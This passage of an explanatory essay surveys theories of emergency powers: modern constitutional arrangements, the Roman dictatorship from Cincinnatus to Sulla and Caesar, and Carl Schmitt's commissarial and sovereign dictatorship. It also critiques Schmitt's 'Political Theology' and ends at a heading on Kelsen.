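# Theories of the State of Exception and Constitutional Dictatorship

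## What emergency powers are and what a theory of them must settle

Emergency powers allow officials to do things during a crisis that ordinary law does not. A government with such powers may detain people without charge, rule by decree, censor the press or send soldiers into its own streets. A state of exception is a period in which a government suspends some or all of the ordinary law in the name of saving the state or its legal order. Writers use the term constitutional dictatorship when a constitution itself provides for a temporary concentration of power in order to restore normal government. Emergency powers are at least as old as the Roman Republic. Bjørnskov and Voigt, in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, report that about 90 percent of the world's constitutions contain explicit emergency provisions, and that at least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between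 1985 and 2014.

France used powers of this kind in 1961. On the night of 21 April, a group of generals backed by part of the army seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from giving up French rule in Algeria. On 23 April de Gaulle invoked Article 16 of the constitution, which covers grave and immediate threats to the institutions of the Republic. According to Revue Politique, the article gives the president full executive and legislative power, though not the power to amend the constitution. De Gaulle made eighteen decisions under it, most of them about public order. He suspended certain liberties, allowed arrests without a judge's warrant, lengthened detention by administrative order and set up two special military courts. The revolt had collapsed by 26 April, but de Gaulle kept the powers until 29 September.

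Much law remained in force despite all this. Parliament had the right to sit throughout, and the president could not dissolve the National Assembly. The measures that replaced the suspended rules were also written legal instruments. Emergencies usually produce much new law, because officials who must change course quickly need new instructions.

### The dilemma

Alexander Hamilton defended such powers in *The Federalist* by arguing that nobody can foresee how large or varied a nation's dangers will be, so nobody can safely fix in advance the means of meeting them. In July 1861, Abraham Lincoln defended his suspension of habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court examine the detention. He asked Congress whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted, and the government fall to pieces, to keep that one law from being broken. *Chaos and Rules* (Gross 2003) treats Lincoln's question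 as the classic statement of the problem.

The other half of the problem is that a government with extraordinary powers may keep them. Gross argues that a crisis makes officials and most of the public more willing to curtail liberty. Courts and legislatures defer to the executive. People give a vivid threat more weight than its probability deserves, and they discount the abstract, future damage to the legal system. In the early 1970s, an investigation by US senators Frank Church and Charles Mathias found that the country had been in a nearly continuous state of emergency since 1933, with about 470 pieces of emergency legislation still in force. Katz and McCubbins (2018) argue in *Constitutions of Exception* that clauses that allow a constitution to be suspended threaten democratic stability, since a suspension often interrupts scheduled elections.

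A government may therefore need emergency powers to get through a crisis, but it may not give them up afterwards. Most states have already decided whether to write these powers into their constitutions, so the remaining question is how to arrange them. Bjørnskov and Voigt count only seventeen countries that ever dropped their constitutional emergency provisions, and all but Austria later restored them.

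### Six questions

Any arrangement for emergency powers has to settle who declares the emergency, who holds the power, what the holder may do, how it ends, who judges the holder afterwards, and who carries out the orders.

The declarer is whoever may proclaim an emergency. Constitutions list events that justify a declaration, such as war or natural disaster, but some body still has to decide whether the event has happened. About a quarter of constitutions with emergency provisions also include a ground as loose as "general danger". Bjørnskov and Voigt found that, among countries with emergency provisions, the share that gave the head of state the right to declare rose from 59 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2017. Over the same period, the share that required another body to approve the declaration rose from 44 to 56 percent.

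The holder is whoever then uses the powers, usually the head of the executive, though under the French state of siege much of the power passes to the army. De Gaulle was both declarer and holder. An official reply from the Assemblée nationale explains that a French president must consult the Constitutional Council before invoking Article 16 and that the council publishes its reasons, but the decision is the president's own.

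Some constitutions grant the holder of emergency powers "all powers necessary", and others list each power in detail. Roughly seven in ten allow the suspension of rights, a share that hardly changed between 1950 and 2017. But the share that protect some rights from suspension rose from about 5 percent in 1979 to almost 26 percent in 2010. Some constitutions also forbid amendments during an emergency, and some provide that every decree lapses when the emergency ends.

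Emergencies can end on a fixed date, by a vote, or when the person holding the powers chooses. By 2017 about 36 percent of constitutions combined a set period with legislative approval for any extension. Article 16 of the French constitution still sets no maximum duration, according to the French government information site Vie publique's *Les pouvoirs exceptionnels définis par l'article 16 de la Constitution*. Since a 2008 reform, the president of either chamber, sixty deputies or sixty senators can ask the Constitutional Council after thirty days whether the conditions for the powers still exist. After sixty days the council reviews the question on its own initiative. Under those rules, the council would have reviewed de Gaulle's five-month use of the powers at least once.

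A court, a legislature or the voters may judge the use of emergency powers afterwards. The French parliament can remove a president who has exceeded those powers. American courts have heard cases about wartime detention, sometimes long after the fighting ended. It is hard to say whether judges have grown bolder or more timid over time, and Bjørnskov and Voigt know of no dataset that would settle the question.

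The remaining question concerns the people who carry out the orders. Bjørnskov and Voigt's own list of six questions overlaps heavily with the one here, but it treats the conditions for an emergency as a separate item and omits the soldiers, police and clerks who do the work. A study of constitutional texts would have little reason to include them. They mattered a great deal in Algiers in April 1961, because part of the army was taking orders from the generals.

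A strict limit on one part of an emergency power can make up for a weak limit on another. A constitution that lets one person declare an emergency, for example, may still restrain that person with a short time limit. Bjørnskov and Voigt built an index of how much emergency power a constitution gives the executive, running from 0 (the tightest limits) to 1 (no effective limits). They added up six components without weighting them, because there is no accepted theory of which matters most. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31. One explanation Bjørnskov and Voigt consider is that autocrats overstep the written limits without political consequences. If that is right, the text of an emergency clause is a poor guide to what a government will do under it.

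### Constitution or statute

In 1961, alongside de Gaulle's Article 16 powers, the government declared a state of emergency under a 1955 act. The cabinet could start this state of emergency by itself, but only Parliament could extend it beyond twelve days. Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004), in *The Law of the Exception*, use the difference between these two instruments to sort emergency regimes. In their neo-Roman model, the constitution itself reserves special powers for the executive to use in a crisis. In their legislative model, parliament delegates the powers by ordinary statute and is then supposed to supervise them by investigating abuses, extending the powers if the danger lasts and perhaps withdrawing them when it passes.

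A statute stays inside the normal constitutional system, where the legislature can amend it by an ordinary vote and a court can test it against the constitution. But a statute is also much easier to change than a constitutional clause, so a frightened majority can loosen it quickly.

The United States relies almost entirely on statutes, and its experience suggests that legislative supervision can weaken over time. Weitzman (2021) argues that the president has only the emergency powers that Congress delegates. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, Congress could at first end an emergency by a vote the president could not veto. The Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), and Congress then changed the procedure, so that ending an emergency over the president's objection now takes two-thirds of both houses. Weitzman thinks the change undermined the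 whole statute. The example is Donald Trump's 2019 declaration of an emergency at the Mexican border to obtain money for a wall.

### Inside the law or outside it

Ferejohn and Pasquino assume in both of their models that emergency action should have a legal basis. Gross sorts positions more broadly, into business as usual, accommodation within the law, and action outside it.

On the business-as-usual view, a government has exactly the same powers in war as in peace. The best-known statement of this view is *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), which concerned Lambdin Milligan, a civilian whom the Union Army had tried before a military commission during the American Civil War. Justice David Davis wrote for the Supreme Court that the Constitution applied equally in war and in peace and already contained every power the government needed to survive. Critics call this view naive or hypocritical, and the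 timing of *Milligan* supports their criticism. The Court decided the case more than a year after the war ended, but in 1863 it had declined to interfere on facts that Gross considers much the same. Chief Justice William Rehnquist later offered a partial defence, arguing that a ruling that comes too late for one war is still a precedent for the next.

Accommodation keeps the ordinary system as far as possible and bends it where the crisis requires. Judges can read existing rules more generously to the government, a legislature can amend ordinary laws or pass special ones, and an executive can claim that its office carries inherent powers (the claim Weitzman denies). The Supreme Court took the judicial route in *Wilson v. New* (1917), when it upheld, by five votes to four, an eight-hour day that Congress had imposed on the railways to head off a national strike. Chief Justice Edward White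 reasoned that an emergency cannot create a power but can be a reason to use one that already exists. The standing objection to accommodation is that it has no obvious stopping point, because each adjustment makes the next one easier, and that the adjusted rules may outlive the crisis.

Two different positions place emergency action outside the law. Political realists hold that legal rules have no place when the survival of the state is at stake. Gross rejects this and proposes the model of extra-legal measures, in which officials openly break the law in a crisis and then submit to public judgement. He intends it to protect the law over the long run.

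Gross also doubts two assumptions behind the older models. The first is that the constitution can and should contain every response to a crisis. The second is that emergency and normal life are separable, so that emergency powers will lapse with the emergency and reach only the people who pose the threat. Scheppele's *Legal and Extralegal Emergencies* describes a simpler division of the field into legalists and extralegalists. This division is easier to apply than Gross's, but it groups Davis with White, even though they disagreed about whether a crisis changes the extent of the government's powers.

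Most of the main theories fit this classification. The Roman dictatorship, an office with a six-month limit, is the oldest well-known case of accommodation. Clinton Rossiter, an American political scientist writing in 1948, also belongs in this group because he accepted constitutional dictatorship and proposed rules for starting, using and ending it. *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) takes the same approach but focuses mainly on how an emergency ends. It proposes a "supermajoritarian escalator" under which each renewal needs a larger legislative majority than the last. David Dyzenhaus, a legal theorist, insists that officials stay within the law. He objects both to legal black holes, where officials face no legal limits, and to grey holes, where limits exist in form but do not bind.

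Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who joined the Nazi cause in 1933, places emergency power outside the law. He held that law can at best name who decides on the exception and can never guide the decision, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Schmitt* explains. John Locke also places it outside the law, with his doctrine of prerogative, a ruler's power to act for the public good without the law's permission and sometimes against it. Gross builds on Locke. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, two American law professors, think that politics restrains a president in a crisis and law mostly does not. *The Bound Executive* (2021) tests this kind of claim against governments' conduct in the COVID-19 pandemic. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben doubts that there is a stable line between power inside the law and power outside it. He writes that the state of exception "tends increasingly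 to appear as the dominant paradigm of government" (quoted in Azure, 2007).

The question now arises for AI because a government may want to stop, seize, restrict or command a highly capable AI system at short notice, and legislators have begun to draft bills on the subject. Such systems can also do work that used to require large numbers of people in an emergency, so a holder of emergency power may need fewer soldiers and officials who are willing to obey.

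## The Roman dictatorship as a separate office with one task

Most modern constitutions give emergency powers to someone already in office. The Roman Republic gave them to a separate official, the dictator, who received one task and had to resign when he finished it. The Romans appointed dictators about 85 times between 501 and 202 BC, and none of them seized control of the state. Political writers since Machiavelli have therefore treated the office as the best evidence that a constitution can grant extraordinary power and get it back. Historians now doubt that it worked the way those writers describe.

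The Republic needed a dictator because it divided power so widely in ordinary times. After the Romans expelled their last king, they elected two consuls each year. Each consul had imperium, the power to command armies and enforce the law, and could veto the other. Lower magistrates were also elected and did their work without reporting to the consuls. Such a government could easily deadlock. The Byzantine historian Zonaras explains that the Romans hated the name of king but wanted a monarch's effectiveness in wars and rebellions, so "they created a kingship with a different name" (*Zonaras 7.13 Part IV*, translated by Sententiae Antiquae, 2016).

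### How the Romans appointed a dictator

Rome had no written constitution, so historians have to infer the rules from what the Romans did. The historian Bret Devereaux, in *The Roman Dictatorship*, reconstructs the usual procedure from the recorded cases.

The Senate, a council of former magistrates, normally first advised the consuls to name a dictator. Its advice did not bind them, but Devereaux knows of only one refusal, in 431 BC. One of the consuls then chose the dictator, and if the two disagreed, they drew lots for the right to choose. A consul could name anyone except himself, so the person who declared the emergency did not receive the emergency powers. A consul who exaggerated a danger would therefore only put himself under another man's command, unless his colleague agreed to name him dictator.

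Dictators were usually former consuls. Livy, in his history of Rome, *Ab urbe condita*, mentions a law that required this, but Devereaux finds no such requirement in practice. In 249 BC the Senate told the consul Publius Claudius Pulcher, who had bungled a military command, to name a dictator. Furious, Pulcher named Claudius Glicia, a slave he had freed. Glicia had to abdicate, but the official list of magistrates kept his name because the appointment was valid.

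Each dictator had a causa, the task for which the consul had named him. The most common formula was *rei gerundae causa* ("for the business to be done"), which usually meant a war. Other dictators held elections while both consuls were away with their armies, put down sedition, or performed a religious rite such as driving a nail into the wall of the temple of Jupiter. In 216 BC Hannibal's army killed so many senators at Cannae that Rome appointed Marcus Fabius Buteo dictator solely to enrol new ones. According to Livy, Buteo said he had no authority to remove the senators already on the list.

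The Romans sometimes enlarged a dictator's task. The historian Mark Wilson follows the office stage by stage in *Dictator* (2021). According to a 2022 review in Bryn Mawr Classical Review, the book describes dictators who took on an extra military job, or who stayed to hold elections or propose laws after finishing their original work.

The dictator then chose a deputy, the master of the horse (*magister equitum*). He could not dismiss this deputy, whose post ended when the dictator resigned. In 217 BC, during Hannibal's invasion, the people imposed a master of the horse on the dictator Quintus Fabius Maximus by law, and later gave the deputy powers equal to Fabius's. Devereaux regards the change as a serious mistake, since Fabius soon had to rescue the deputy from a defeat.

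The dictator visibly outranked the consuls. A consul walked behind twelve lictors, attendants who carried bundles of rods, while a dictator had twenty-four outside the city boundary. He could have citizens executed, and they could not appeal to the people against his sentences. Zonaras adds that the dictator could take nothing from public funds without a vote.

The consuls and other magistrates kept their posts while a dictator served, but historians disagree about how far they could obstruct him. In *Roman Dictatorship*, the legal theorist Lukas van den Berge writes that no other magistrate could veto the dictator's decisions. Devereaux makes an exception for the tribunes of the plebs, whose job was to protect the common citizens. He thinks they stayed outside the dictator's power and, by the third century BC, could do a good deal to block the dictator.

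The dictator ended his own term by resigning. Devereaux puts the limit at six months or the length of the task, whichever was shorter.

### Cincinnatus and Valerius

Livy's most famous dictator is Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus. In 458 BC the Aequi, a neighbouring people, trapped the army of the consul Minucius in its camp. Five horsemen slipped past the enemy outposts and brought the news to Rome. The other consul came home but did little, and the Romans agreed to call on Cincinnatus. In Livy's account, the Senate's deputation found him working on his four-acre field across the Tiber. He asked his wife to fetch his toga, and once he had put it on, the deputation told him he was dictator.

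Cincinnatus beat the Aequi, made them walk under a yoke of spears and gave all the plunder to his own soldiers. He told the consul Minucius to serve as a staff officer until he showed the spirit of a consul, and Minucius gave up the consulship. Livy says that Cincinnatus resigned on the sixteenth day, although he had received the office for six months. He stayed that long only for the trial of Marcus Volscius, which the tribunes were too afraid of Cincinnatus to obstruct. So even the model dictator let his authority influence a trial at home after he had won the war.

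Manius Valerius became dictator in 494 BC because of unrest at home. The plebeians, Rome's common citizens, were rioting over debt. The senator Appius Claudius blamed the right of appeal, which in his view left the consuls able to threaten offenders but not to punish them. He proposed a dictator "from whom there is no appeal". The Senate agreed and nearly appointed Appius himself, but the consuls and the older patricians made sure that the office went to Valerius, a man of moderate temper. The plebeians understood that the Senate wanted a dictator to use against them, but according to Livy they did not fear Valerius, because his brother had carried the law that gave them the right of appeal.

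Valerius made promises to the debtors, raised an army and defeated the Sabines. Meanwhile, soldiers under one of the consuls suspected their commander of dragging out a campaign until the dictator's term expired, so that the promises would lapse. After the armies won, Valerius asked the Senate to settle the treatment of debtors, but it voted him down. He told the senators that he would rather face a revolution as a private citizen than as dictator, and resigned. In Livy's account, the plebeians cheered him on his way home. The Senate then tried to keep the soldiers under arms, and they withdrew in protest to a hill called the Sacred Mount.

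Devereaux takes Valerius's resignation as a sign that a dictator could use his power only for his causa, the task he was appointed to do. On this view, Valerius had a military task and could not use the office to settle a quarrel at home. Livy's own account reads more like a political defeat. Appius had wanted a dictator because of the riots, and Livy says the moneylenders had enough influence to leave even the dictator powerless. On either reading, Valerius failed to get debt relief past the Senate, even though no citizen could appeal against him.

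### What the numbers show

Both stories need some caution. Livy lived from 59 BC to AD 17, more than four centuries after the events, and van den Berge points out that he wrote largely to give readers examples of good and bad character. Livy admits he is not certain when the dictatorship began or who held it first.

Historians' counts of Roman dictatorships differ slightly. Devereaux gives about 85 terms and about 70 men, and warns that in a few years nobody is sure who the dictator was, which makes it hard to tell how many served twice. Van den Berge counts 88 dictatorships up to 202 BC. A few cases rest on very thin evidence. The Byzantine writer John Lydus, for example, mentions a dictator in about 463 BC who does not appear in the official list for that year, and modern scholars disagree about whether to accept him. Totals also depend on whether historians count terms or men, and whether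 they include Sulla and Caesar.

No count of Roman dictators includes one before Sulla who took over the state. This record is impressive, but it is weaker evidence than 85 successes out of 85 suggests, because a man appointed to drive a nail into a temple wall, or to preside over one election, had little opportunity for a coup. The dictators who commanded armies are a better test, and van den Berge counts twelve dictatorships in the years of Hannibal's invasion alone, when Rome was in most danger.

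After 202 BC the Romans appointed no dictator for about 120 years. They were now fighting in Greece, Spain, Africa and Syria, where a defeat did not threaten the city. They sent proconsuls instead, commanders with a consul's powers in one province and no colleague to veto them. Wilson adds two political reasons, according to the Bryn Mawr review. With proconsuls abroad, one consul could usually be in Rome to hold the elections, so the Romans no longer needed dictators for that. The nobles in the Senate also preferred to manage crises collectively rather than entrust the most serious tasks to one man.

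### Sulla and Caesar

Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the title in 82 BC, after he had fought his way into Rome. One consul was dead and the other had fled. In that situation, the Senate customarily chose an interrex, who served for five days and whose only job was to hold an election for new consuls. Sulla instead made the interrex propose a law appointing Sulla dictator. The assembly passed it while Sulla's soldiers were killing thousands of his opponents. Appian, in *Civil Wars*, a history from the second century AD, calls the vote a "pretence of an election" and says that Sulla took the office by force. Julius Caesar also became dictator through a special law, in 49 BC.

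| | Old dictatorship, 501–202 BC | Sulla, 82–79 BC | Caesar, 49–44 BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A consul's nomination, usually on the Senate's advice | A law, under threat from Sulla's army | A law that a praetor proposed |
| Task | A particular war, election, rite or disturbance | Reform of the constitution | Reform of the constitution, by 44 BC at the latest |
| Lawmaking | Proposals to an assembly, which voted | By decree | By decree |
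| Tribunes | Outside the dictator's power, according to Devereaux | No power over Sulla | Caesar threatened them with violence |
| Term | Six months or the length of the task (disputed) | No limit | Several renewals, then "forever" |

Devereaux concludes that Sulla created a new office and gave it an old name. The nineteenth-century German historian Theodor Mommsen had said much the same in *The History of Rome*. Wilson judges Sulla less harshly, noting that he carried out his proscriptions, the official lists of enemies to be killed, while he was still a proconsul, and that as dictator he mostly reformed institutions and then resigned, as earlier dictators had done. The Roman historian Velleius Paterculus, in a passage translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Sulla As Dictator and the Evils of Civil War*, attributes the cruelty to Sulla's time as dictator. Whoever is right about the killings,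 Sulla chose his own task, and only he could decide when it was finished.

Caesar had himself made "dictator forever" in February 44 BC, and a group of senators killed him on 15 March. Wilson suggests that the Latin *perpetuus* may have meant "without interruption", so Caesar could still have stepped down one day. After the assassination, Mark Antony passed a law that abolished the dictatorship and set the death penalty for anyone who accepted the office.

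In his *Discourses on Livy*, Niccolò Machiavelli defended the office against the charge that it had led to tyranny, writing that "dictatorial authority did good, and not harm, to the Roman Republic". He argued that Sulla and Caesar became tyrants because they were ambitious generals with loyal armies, not because they had the name or rank of dictator. In his view, Caesar was not a true dictator, because a true dictator served for a limited time and could do nothing to "diminish the state", such as taking authority away from the Senate or the people.

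Later events support the first part of his defence. Sulla and Caesar both marched on Rome before they became dictators, so the office cannot have given them their armies. In 22 BC the Romans offered the dictatorship to Augustus, Caesar's heir, who declined it because he had found other ways to hold absolute power. The second part is weaker, since Machiavelli protects the office's reputation partly by not counting its worst holder as a true dictator. It also leaves out what Devereaux sees as Sulla's lasting harm, the precedent he set for Caesar.

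### The textbook rules

Machiavelli's two conditions, a limited term and no power to change the constitution, became the standard account of the dictatorship. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, in *The Social Contract*, limited the term to six months and denied the dictator the power to make laws. Mommsen turned the account into a legal system in his later work on Roman constitutional law. In that system, the dictatorship ended when the consul who appointed the dictator left office or after six months, whichever came first. Rossiter relied on the same two limits when he called the dictatorship "the most unique and successful constitutional emergency institution in all recorded history". Ackerman also cites Rome as a case of strict formal limits, and van den Berge criticises him for misplaced confidence.

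The records do not fit these rules well. The Dutch legal historian Marc de Wilde (2012), in *The Dictator's Trust*, argues that moral and religious norms restrained dictators as much as formal limits did. He found that six of 94 recorded dictators seem to have stayed in office well beyond six months, and van den Berge reports that no surviving source mentions a dispute over this. Van den Berge does not name the six. If the 94 include Sulla and Caesar, fewer than six of those who overstayed held the old office.

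Devereaux still holds that no dictator before Sulla served longer than six months, and the ancient texts give him some support. Appian says the old office lasted "for six months only", and Livy mentions a six-month grant to Cincinnatus. In Livy's account of 494 BC, even ordinary soldiers assume that the dictator's term will expire.

To reconcile the evidence, Wilson suggests that the time limit may have applied to the first dictators and then fallen out of use, because they set a stricter example by resigning as soon as they had finished. He also argues that Sulla would not have risked the validity of all his acts by breaking a known rule. This argument is less persuasive, because the law that appointed Sulla set no time limit for him to break.

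The Romans seem to have cared more about the dictator's task than about the time limit on his office. In the 66 cases the Bryn Mawr review mentions, Wilson found only one dictator who tried to stay on after his mandate had ended.

The political theorist Nomi Claire Lazar (2009), in *The Rule of Law and the Roman Dictatorship*, calls the office "widely cited but ill understood". She identifies seven dictators who passed laws that significantly changed the structure of government. In 287 BC, the plebeians walked out of the city in a quarrel over debt. The dictator Quintus Hortensius ended the walkout with one such law, which made the plebeian assembly's resolutions binding on all citizens without the Senate's approval.

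This finding counts more against Machiavelli's rule than Rousseau's. Devereaux says that a dictator could not make a law alone but could propose one to an assembly, so Rousseau was right in a narrow sense. But Hortensius took authority from the Senate, which Machiavelli said a true dictator could not do. Machiavelli's rule may have been less strict than his readers think. Van den Berge cites de Wilde's *Why Dictatorial Authority Did Good, and not Harm, to the Roman Republic* (2018) for the view that Machiavelli allowed a dictator to introduce new laws when the state needed them to return to normal and to its first principles.

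Mommsen's method probably shaped much of the textbook version. He wanted to extract a closed system of principles from the scattered sources on Roman public law, as German scholars had done for Roman private law. The legal sociologist Eugen Ehrlich objected in 1913 that most of the resulting rules were Mommsen's own work and had never governed anything in Rome.

### Why dictators gave the power back

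If the formal limits were this loose, something else must have helped to contain the office. De Wilde argues that it was *fides*, or good faith and trustworthiness. Cicero called fides the foundation of justice and wrote that a magistrate held his powers as "a sacred trust". Fides was also a goddess, with a temple near Jupiter's on the Capitol, and Romans told many stories about good faith. In one, a schoolmaster from a besieged town brings his pupils to the Roman general Camillus as hostages. Camillus is disgusted and has the children whip their teacher home, and the town is so impressed that it surrenders. A dictator who kept his power would have broken a religious and moral duty that everyone around him recognised. Lazar argues more broadly that no state is ruled purely by law, and that laws and institutions are only some of the things that restrain power.

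Devereaux offers a more material explanation, that dictators "simply lacked the tools necessary to overthrow the state". The army was a militia of citizens who also voted in the assemblies, so a dictator who wanted to rule would have had to persuade them to abolish their own power. He had only a few months of command in which to win their personal loyalty. The other magistrates were still in office and could refuse to cooperate if he overstayed his term.

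The case for formal rules still has support. The New Rambler's *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law* discusses a book by Benjamin Straumann, who argues that emergency dictatorship was subject to constitutional law, meaning politically important rules that are harder to change than ordinary ones. That definition doesn't require a rule to be written down, so the customary ban on a consul's naming himself dictator could count as constitutional law. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what to call a custom that everybody obeyed.

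The timing favours Devereaux's explanation. By the first century BC, generals were keeping the same armies for years. Sulla's men had served under him for more than five years when he marched on Rome for the second time, and Caesar commanded in Gaul from 58 to 50 BC. The temple of Fides still stood and Cicero still praised good faith, so the ideal alone cannot explain why the old restraint failed. Our knowledge of that restraint comes largely from Cicero and Livy, who wrote as the Republic was collapsing or after it had gone and had reasons to idealise earlier Romans.

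But in the earlier record, soldiers and magistrates do not always stand up to a dictator. In 458 BC a consul resigned when the dictator Cincinnatus rebuked him, the tribunes were afraid to interfere with a trial, and the soldiers voted Cincinnatus a gold crown. The Bryn Mawr reviewer also thinks it debatable that early dictators could not count on a loyal army. The best evidence for Devereaux comes from cases where a dictator met resistance, as when the Senate defeated Valerius and the people gave another man power equal to Fabius's. In 368 BC the dictator Camillus tried and failed to make the plebeians obey, and his successor had to offer them a major compromise.

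These explanations are more compatible than their proponents sometimes suggest. A citizen army and independent magistrates help explain why a dictator who wanted to keep power would probably have failed, but not why Cincinnatus left after sixteen days when he could have stayed for months. Custom, good faith and ambition explain that better. Devereaux points out that a quick, public resignation was good for a politician's reputation.

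Van den Berge uses the role of good faith in Rome to argue that officials can depart from legal formalities in an emergency and still be bound by the principles beneath the law, so Gross's proposal to let them act outside the law is unnecessary. If Devereaux is right about the army, though, those principles held partly because the soldiers were also voters and soon went home. A modern state that adopted the principle of public trust without that kind of army would lack part of what kept the Roman office safe.

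## Schmitt on who decides that an emergency exists

In the Roman Republic, one official declared an emergency and another received the power to deal with it. Carl Schmitt thought declaring the emergency mattered more than receiving that power. In his view, whoever can decide that an emergency exists, and what to do about it, is the real ruler of a state, however carefully its constitution divides power.

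According to the 2014 English edition of his *Dictatorship*, Schmitt worked from 1915 on the army staff in Munich that administered martial law in Bavaria. He was still in Munich in April 1919, when radical socialists proclaimed a soviet republic. Volunteer troops put it down within weeks and executed hundreds of communists. Germany adopted the Weimar constitution that August. Schmitt published *Dictatorship* in 1921 and *Political Theology* in 1922, and spent much of the next decade arguing about the constitution's emergency clause, Article 48.

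### Commissarial and sovereign dictatorship

*Dictatorship* defines a dictator as someone with a specific task to complete. Schmitt compares dictatorship to self-defence, because an enemy's attack defines the task, and the dictator may set aside any legal restraint that keeps him from completing it. A ruler who has no definite goal and does not aim to make his own power unnecessary is only a despot. By this definition, most absolute monarchs were not dictators, since they routinely ruled without limits.

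A commissarial dictator receives his task from an existing authority and suspends the constitution to protect it. Schmitt regards Lincoln as the chief spokesman for this idea. One of his examples is England under Oliver Cromwell, who dissolved Parliament in January 1655 and then governed through eleven major-generals. They collected a special tax from royalists, disarmed political enemies and arrested suspects. Each held all the powers of the state in his district, but only as Cromwell's agent. Cromwell gave up the arrangement in 1656.

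A sovereign dictator removes the whole existing order to make room for a new constitution. In a 1926 summary of his theory, published in English by Endnotes, Schmitt gives the example of the national assembly that met at Weimar in 1919. The old constitution had gone and the new one was not yet in force, so the assembly could use state power without legal limits. A revolutionary party can also be a sovereign dictator if it seizes power in the name of the people's true will and promises to step aside once the people can express that will freely. Schmitt notes that the party itself decides when that moment has come.

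Schmitt thought sovereign dictatorship was more than force, because sovereign dictators appeal to what Emmanuel Sieyès, a theorist of the French Revolution, called constituent power, the people's power to give themselves a constitution. No constitution can bind this power, because every constitution comes from it. But a people without a constitution has no agreed way to give instructions. Schmitt recognized this, and wrote that such a dictator "dictates to his superior" while claiming authority from that same superior. He did not count Cromwell as a sovereign dictator, because Cromwell claimed his mission from God and not from the people.

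During a crisis, commissarial and sovereign dictators may suspend the same rights and use the same troops. They differ mainly in what they intend to do at the end, and they can lie about that. A more practical test is whether anyone can recall the dictator. Cromwell could recall his major-generals, but nobody could recall the party in Schmitt's other example. By this test, Schmitt's classification of the German president as a commissarial dictator depended largely on whether the Reichstag, the German parliament, could really make him stop.

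### The argument of *Political Theology*

*Political Theology* opens with the sentence "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," a definition Agamben later built on. George Schwab, the book's translator, explains that Schmitt wanted to put a person back into a theory of the state that had come to consist of impersonal rules. Schmitt uses "exception" to mean an extreme danger to the state, which someone meets with unlimited authority by suspending the entire existing order, so not every emergency decree or police measure counts as one.

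1. Every legal rule presupposes a normal situation. Rules apply to a fairly regular everyday life, and no rule can apply to chaos.
2. No rule can describe every emergency in advance or list every measure that one may require. At most, a constitution can name the person who is to act.
3. Someone therefore has to decide both whether an extreme emergency exists and what to do to end it.
4. Whoever makes that decision free of other people's control is sovereign. He stands outside the normal legal system but still belongs to it, because he decides whether to suspend the constitution.

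Schmitt concluded that the legal order "rests on a decision and not on a norm". He thought that liberal constitutions, with their divided powers and mutual controls, were meant to abolish the sovereign but only hid him. He also complained that John Locke's theory of the constitutional state had no place for the exception, although Locke allowed rulers a prerogative to act against the law.

### Whether the steps follow

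Schmitt's claim that legal rules need a normal situation in order to apply is the easiest to accept. A court cannot try cases in a city where gunmen have driven out the judges. But few emergencies disrupt a whole country at once. In April 1961, rebel generals held Algiers while the French parliament kept its right to sit in Paris. Rules also differ in how much normality they need. An election needs open roads and voters who dare to leave home, while a rule that a decree lapses after thirty days needs only officials who will stop enforcing it on time.

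No law can list every emergency, but ordinary rules are incomplete too. A law that requires drivers to take reasonable care does not list every careless act, and a judge who applies it has to use judgement without being free to decide whatever he likes. In *Political Theology*, Schmitt first says that the decision on the exception cannot be "entirely derived" from a norm, which is hard to deny. A few pages later he says that the decision is free "from all normative ties", which does not follow. A constitution could let a president judge whether a riot endangers the state and still forbid him to torture the rioters or to keep his powers for more than sixty days.

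Schmitt allows that mutual control, a time limit or a list of powers would make the question of sovereignty "less significant", but he denies that they could eliminate it, because any such limit might turn out to be fatal. A sixty-day limit, for example, could run out with an enemy army outside the capital. Officials might then have a strong reason to break the limit, but it would still bind them. Gross's model of extra-legal measures depends on this, since officials can openly break a law only if it still binds them.

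#### Must rules already recognise the decider?

Suppose a president and a general each announce an emergency and give opposite orders. Officials who obey the president will usually do so because rules about elections and offices establish who the president is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly objects that legal systems contain rules of competence, which settle who may decide, as well as rules about what to decide. A constitution can therefore leave the content of a decision open and still be the source of the authority to make it.

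On the encyclopedia's reading, Schmitt would answer that a sovereign does not need legal recognition. Whoever can suspend the law and restore order is sovereign, because the law applies only in the normal conditions that he secures. But this answer conflicts with the second chapter of Schmitt's book, where he agrees with Rousseau that power proves nothing in law, since a robber's pistol is also power. If the ability to suspend the law is enough, a gang that overran the capital could be sovereign. Otherwise, something has to distinguish the president from the gang, and the obvious candidate is a rule. Schmitt could appeal to constituent power and say that the president acts for the people while the gang does not, but then somebody has to decide who speaks for the people.

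The encyclopedia points out that in many Western democracies no person or body could successfully suspend the law altogether. These countries may be badly prepared for an extreme emergency, but they plainly have legal orders. So Schmitt's claim has to be that law loses its legitimacy when nobody guarantees normal conditions, which is weaker than the claim that law does not exist without a sovereign.

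#### Can several bodies share the decision?

Schmitt took from Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French jurist, the idea that sovereignty is indivisible. Bodin reasoned that if a prince had to consult a senate before he suspended a law, his subjects could do without him. The prince would then rule at some times and the people at others, which Bodin thought absurd.

States have nevertheless shared the decision between institutions, as the Roman Senate and consuls did. Germany did something similar in 1923, during the occupation of the Ruhr and a ruinous inflation. Schneider (1953) recounts in *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* that the Reichstag passed two Enabling Acts that let the cabinet make rules with the force of law. The October act covered whatever the cabinet considered necessary and urgent in financial, economic and social matters. The acts set a model in which the power lapsed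 if another government took office. The historian Stibbe argues that the centrist parties had learned from the First World War to prefer a temporary dictatorship on parliament's terms to one under the army.

Schmitt's best answer is that bodies can share the decision only while they agree, because once they disagree, one of them must prevail, and that one was sovereign all along. But a constitution can let different bodies make the final decision on different questions. It can also settle a deadlock with a default, such as a rule that emergency powers end unless the legislature renews them. Then no one has to decide that the emergency is over for the powers to end. Schmitt could reply that a president with an army may ignore the default. That is a serious worry, but it is a prediction about how presidents and soldiers will behave, and it does not follow from the incompleteness of rules.

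### Kelsen's answer

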